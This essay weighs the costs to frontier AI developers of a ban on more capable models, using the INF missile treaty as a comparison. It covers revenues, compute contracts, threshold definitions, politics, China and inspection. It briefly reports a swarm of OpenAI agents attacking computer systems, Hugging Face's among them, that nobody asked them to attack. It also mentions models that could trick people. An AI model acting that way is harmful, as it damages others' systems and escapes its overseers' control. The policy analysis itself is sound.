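A ban on building more capable AI would meet few of the conditions that held for the missiles in 1987. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. In late 2026 its leading developers are growing fast, much of their value depends on models they have not yet built, and no government has decided to do without the technology. The ban would come closest to meeting the condition of follow-on work, because developers could keep selling their existing models.

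| Condition | INF missiles, 1987 | A ban on more capable AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production nearly finished | Yes | No: spending is still growing |
| Small revenue share | Yes | No for Anthropic and OpenAI, closer to yes for Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| Follow-on work | Yes | Largely, if current models stay legal |
| Narrow class | Yes | Possible, but nobody has agreed on a definition |
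| One buyer that has decided to stop | Yes | No |
| Strong political backing | Yes | Not yet |
| Matching sacrifice | Yes | No: the United States and China have only talked |
| Verifiable ban | Yes | Partly, and untested |

### Current sales

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sell little apart from AI. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the three months to September, up from $11.56 billion in the previous three months and $1.38 billion a year earlier. At that rate, the company would take in about $68 billion a year.

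Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% that quarter, after more than doubling in the second. An operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because Anthropic had rented $5 billion of computing power on short contracts, which cost more than long ones.

OpenAI is smaller and loses more money. It told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the same quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). The Wall Street Journal judged that the company "remains far off from profitability", according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by the end of November sales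 were running at about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier, and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's own projections.

The INF Treaty cost Martin Marietta at most 3.4% of a year's sales. Anthropic and OpenAI get nearly all of their sales from AI models, so a ban on all AI models would destroy both companies. But a ban only on models more capable than today's would leave these sales legal.

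### The value of models that do not exist yet

The missile makers also lost potential sales, such as those of the Pershing IB, but these were small and uncertain. Future products matter far more to AI developers. Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about 22 times its annual revenue at the September rate. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, the most ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

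Investors who pay 22 times sales expect a great deal of growth. Some of it could come from more people using existing models. By September 2026, customers who were already buying from Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, and part of that increase surely came from wider use of the same kind of product. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the $1.5 trillion depends on better models. Even if only a tenth does, the loss would be $150 billion, about 600 times the Pershing procurement that the Army expected to avoid through 1995, or more than 200 times after inflation.

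A tenth is probably too low. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's first filing, that the core of its business plan is recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company also claimed a possible market of $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the US economy.

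Recent sales do seem to follow the newest models. The Information linked OpenAI's better quarter partly to demand for its more recent models. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed partly because customers disliked some of its models while OpenAI's new Astra model impressed them. But this evidence overstates what a general ban would cost AI companies. Customers were switching to whichever company had the better model, and if nobody could build a better one, no company could lose customers that way. The danger is that weaker rivals could keep improving until they reached the legal limit. Once several companies sold models of about the same quality, prices would fall.

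The developers have also made spending commitments that the missile makers never had to make. Martin Marietta's record order book consisted of payments its customers had agreed to make, whereas Anthropic has agreed to pay other companies about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing power and data centres. That averages about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its annual revenue at the September rate. Anthropic could use the computers to run models that were still legal for customers, but it would need far more sales to pay for them comfortably.

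### Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the chip makers

The larger technology companies look more like General Dynamics, which lost the GLCM with little effect on its business. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, and Amazon had more than $700 billion. Microsoft had about $282 billion in the year to June 2025. Most of this came from advertising, retail, software and renting out computers, and those businesses would remain legal.

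They would still lose something, because they rent computers to the specialised developers. Anthropic alone has promised Google's cloud business about $121 billion over many years, a total equal to nearly a third of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. Google and Amazon also own part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. A ban would therefore hurt them through their customers and investments as well as their own models.

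Chip makers depend on AI more than the diversified companies do. Nvidia, the largest, got about nine-tenths of its revenue from data-centre products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Many of those chips run existing models, which a ban on new models would not stop. But Nvidia, like Hercules, would lose business before its customers did, because a developer that could not train a larger model would cancel its order for extra chips before it lost any customers of its own. The big difference from 1987 is Nvidia's size. It is worth more than most of its customers, while Hercules was a subcontractor with other work.

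### Is AI production anywhere near its end?

The Pershing II orders had ended well before the treaty, but AI developers are still placing larger orders each year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the 2.5-fold rate, the chips sold in a quarter would have about 16 times the present computing power after three years.

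Some investors seemed to doubt in the autumn of 2026 that this could last. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology shares, fell 5.5% on 5 November, and an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Reuters (2026) reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Yet Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on their first day, while American indexes stood at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026). Investors had become more selective, but they were still willing to pay for a leading developer.

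If a crash left AI developers unable to raise money for larger models, they might have less reason to resist a ban on building them, much as the Army's budget gave the Pershing II's contractors less reason to fight the INF Treaty. A crash would be a weak basis for a treaty, though, because a company short of money and tied to $895 billion of contracts could just as easily lobby for government help. The Army also knew how many Pershing IIs it wanted, whereas no AI developer has a planned final number of models.

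### What could developers sell under a ban?

Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the condition of follow-on work. A contractor sells a missile once, but an AI developer earns money every time someone uses a model, so existing models would keep producing revenue after a ban on their successors. Developers could make them cheaper and faster, connect them to more software and adapt them to particular trades. Many customers have barely begun to use the models already on sale.

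Developers have also discussed a version of this arrangement without a treaty. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some people think one solution is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell outsiders only products built with them, for instance in science and mathematics. A developer could make good money this way. But a ban on building stronger models would also take away the models that the company uses itself.

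Staff would have other work too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to spend any time they gain on making models safer. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" for research into how AI goes wrong, and estimates that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Researchers who now train larger models could presumably do much of this work. It would not earn the company much, though, whereas in Kurth's account of the arms industry the new contract brought the factory money as well as work.

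### Could a treaty define the class narrowly?

The INF Treaty defined the missiles it covered fairly clearly, by ground launch and range. Proposals for limiting AI have defined what they cover in at least three ways: by what a model can do, how much computing its training took, and whether AI did the work of building it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the most precise measure of ability in November 2026. He called for industry-wide limits based on a shared metric, perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*). Developers would agree not to cross set thresholds until researchers had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

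OpenAI also published scores for its own models, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Newer models score below 0.8, where Pachocki says transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear. If the scale uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is about the same as in a choice among 2.7 equally likely options. At 0.76, the lowest score that Faisal gives, the number of options is 2.1.

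A perplexity limit, like a range limit, is a number and leaves everything on the other side of the line alone. But it would be easier to evade than a range limit, because a developer could train a model to predict the test text badly and still do everything else well. The treaty would need secret test texts and inspectors with access to the model itself. Perplexity also misses some gains in capability. Mills describes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, as one of the techniques behind recent rapid gains. A developer could use it to make a legal model much more capable without necessarily improving its prediction of text.

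Computing power is easier to check from outside. Keep the Future Human, a policy proposal, would have companies operating in the United States register every training run above 10^25 calculations. It also sets rules for chip makers, with extra requirements for chips in closely linked clusters that can do 10^18 calculations a second. Such a cluster would need about 116 days at full speed to reach the registration threshold. The proposal requires only registration above that threshold, but a treaty could use a similar one to forbid training. A fixed threshold would allow more capable models each year, because developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of computing. The INF Treaty's 500-kilometre range threshold did not loosen in this way between 1987 and 2019.

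The remaining approach targets AI that builds better AI. According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, whether to curb this is the biggest question in the current debate about slowing AI development. A ban on it would be the narrowest of the three, because every product could stay on sale and all ordinary research would remain legal. It would also be the hardest to define, because AI already does part of this work at the leading companies, and negotiators would have to say how much human involvement is enough.

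### Buyers, elections and Congress

The missiles had one buyer, but more than a billion people now use AI, and Anthropic alone has more than 11,900 customers that each paid it at least $100,000 over a year, so no single buyer could end the product by changing its mind. Governments are also less willing to give up AI than the Joint Chiefs were to give up the Pershing II. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November essay, says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

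An AI company in a dispersed market can also oppose the president's policy more safely than Martin Marietta could, because it would keep most of its customers. AI companies and their investors have used this freedom to fund political groups. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. After adjusting for inflation, Leading the Future's initial pledges were more than ten times what the ten largest defence contractors gave candidates in the 1986 elections, although this compares independent spending with direct gifts.

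None of this spending concerned a treaty, but it shows how much the industry can spend when it thinks a law matters. It also shows that the companies disagree with each other, whereas no missile maker paid for a campaign in favour of arms control.

The closest proposal in Congress to a ban is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far surpasses people and also systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason (2026) argued that it would criminalise today's AI. If that is right, the bill does not meet the condition that a ban cover only a narrow class, and companies could attack it as a ban on products that people already use. Casar has since described a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement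 alone, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be much harder to present as a threat to customers.

The president does not back either idea. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". A treaty on AI would need 67 votes if every senator voted, and it would probably need a president who wanted it at least as much as Reagan wanted the INF Treaty.

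### China and inspection

The INF Treaty's lopsided terms favoured the United States, but a limit on AI would restrict American companies more than Chinese ones. Amodei writes that the United States leads in AI, so a limit set just above the best American models would stop American companies at once while letting Chinese companies legally catch up. American senators would likely object to that. Negotiators could offer China access to chips, for example, in return for accepting a lower limit, but Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls.

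Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained this. In September, the two governments had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The AI talks have not reached specific numbers, which the missile talks had done by the Reykjavik summit.

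Inspection may be an easier problem than the politics. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, as some bank supervisors do, with the same access as employees. He calls this the key step for checking any promise to slow down, and Anthropic has committed to admitting such evaluators. They would see much more than the Soviet inspectors at the gates in Magna did. Training sites would also be hard to hide, because training a leading model takes a large building full of chips. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 used an estimated 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI.

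A finished model is much harder to track, because it is a set of files that someone can copy. Evaluators inside willing companies would also find nothing about a secret government programme. The pace of AI progress is another difficulty. Amodei argues that since about the summer of 2026 AI has been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. If so, a country that cheated for six months might gain a lead that others could not close, which would matter more than a few hidden SS-20s ever could have.

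### Would the companies fight a ban?

There is a serious case that the AI industry would accept limits more readily than its finances suggest. In September, Amodei called on developers to slow down, and major developers backed the call, though policymakers' reactions were mixed (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Pachocki's proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. Altman and Brockman then wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). No executive at Martin Marietta or General Dynamics is known to have said anything similar about missiles.

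Their employees are even more worried. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest models, and some say that training should stop. One researcher said that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. These employees have some influence because companies compete hard for researchers. Amodei says in the November essay that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, rival companies soon take an interest in it. He has an interest in making this claim because he runs Anthropic, but it is plausible.

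Anthropic's managers could also survive a decision that cost shareholders money, because they have protections that the chief executive of an ordinary arms company lacked. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the law requires the company to weigh its public purpose against its investors' interests. A single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board.

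Companies also have a commercial reason to want shared limits, because a developer loses customers if it slows down alone but not if everyone slows down together. Amodei makes this point and adds that some kinds of cooperation between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Mowshowitz similarly interprets the securities filing to mean that Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A binding rule could therefore benefit the companies, as the 1993 convention benefited the chemical manufacturers who supported it.

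The first reason to expect heavy resistance is that the same executives oppose a halt to AI development. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing it is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The law he proposes includes speed limits against full recursive self-improvement but lets companies keep building better models. OpenAI calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI, and its proposed limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. The INF Treaty, by contrast, was permanent and did not allow an improved Pershing missile.

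Karpf doubts that the industry should set its own pace. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when he asked everyone to slow down, and a slower race would help whoever was in front. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and had already delayed work on one model to improve security.

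Public support for limits commits a company to little until those limits include a number. The best available test is how each company responds when Casar or anyone else publishes the text of a narrow ban. Supporting the ban would be a concession only if the company's planned models would cross its threshold. The missile contractors had little reason to speak out in 1987, but AI developers have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, which suggests they will resist.

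### A ban drawn as narrowly as the INF Treaty

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody may train or run a general-purpose model that scores below 0.70 on Pachocki's scale, using an agreed set of secret texts. The 0.70 figure is invented. It is 0.06 below the 0.76 model's score, and that gap is three-quarters of the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so developers would have room for one modest improvement. But equal steps on the scale need not bring equal gains in ability, and the step below 0.8 seems to have brought large gains.

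The treaty would stop the training of much larger models, and with it most of the orders for the data centres that would train them. It would still allow the models already on sale, further training by reinforcement learning, and any number of copies of a legal model working together. The last of these matters because the incident that alarmed Amodei involved a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A ban on better text prediction would not stop developers from running larger swarms of legal models. The INF Treaty had a similar gap, which its manufacturers welcomed, in that it did not cover the sea-launched Tomahawk.

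| Who | What they would keep | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sales of about $17 billion a quarter | Growth that depends on better models, and a use for part of $895 billion of computing |
| OpenAI | Sales of about $10 billion a quarter | The same kind of growth, while still losing money |
| Google, Amazon, Microsoft | Advertising, retail, software and most cloud business | Some orders from AI developers and part of the value of their stakes in them |
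| Chip makers | Orders for chips that run legal models | Orders for chips to train banned ones |
| Users | Everything they use now | Later improvements, including any in medicine |
| The US government | Today's models for its own use | Part of its lead over China |

OpenAI might be hit harder than Anthropic despite its smaller sales, because it is further from profit and needs investors to believe in its growth. Google might do better than both, because it can pay for its AI work from advertising and rivals would be unable to take its customers by building a better model.

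Negotiators could narrow the ban further and forbid only AI research in which no person makes the main decisions. Congress could try this rule at home first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses slowing a broader category, any AI above a chosen level of ability, but it suggests that starting with domestic rules may be sensible even for people who want an international agreement. Under the narrow rule, developers would lose no current sales and could still build better models as fast as their own staff could work. They would lose the speedup from automated research, which, on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic has told investors it needs.

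The treaty would also require AI companies to delete existing models that score below 0.70. Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, according to Mills, and some may already score below that level. The missile manufacturers had already sold the GLCMs that crews sawed up, but AI developers own their models, so they would bear the whole loss unless a government paid them.

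The treaty's date would therefore matter a great deal to the companies. A ban costs a developer least after its current models have earned back their cost and before it has paid for the next ones. The Pershing II reached such a point in 1985. Anthropic's computing contracts run for about two decades, so it has already begun to commit money to models that such a treaty would forbid.
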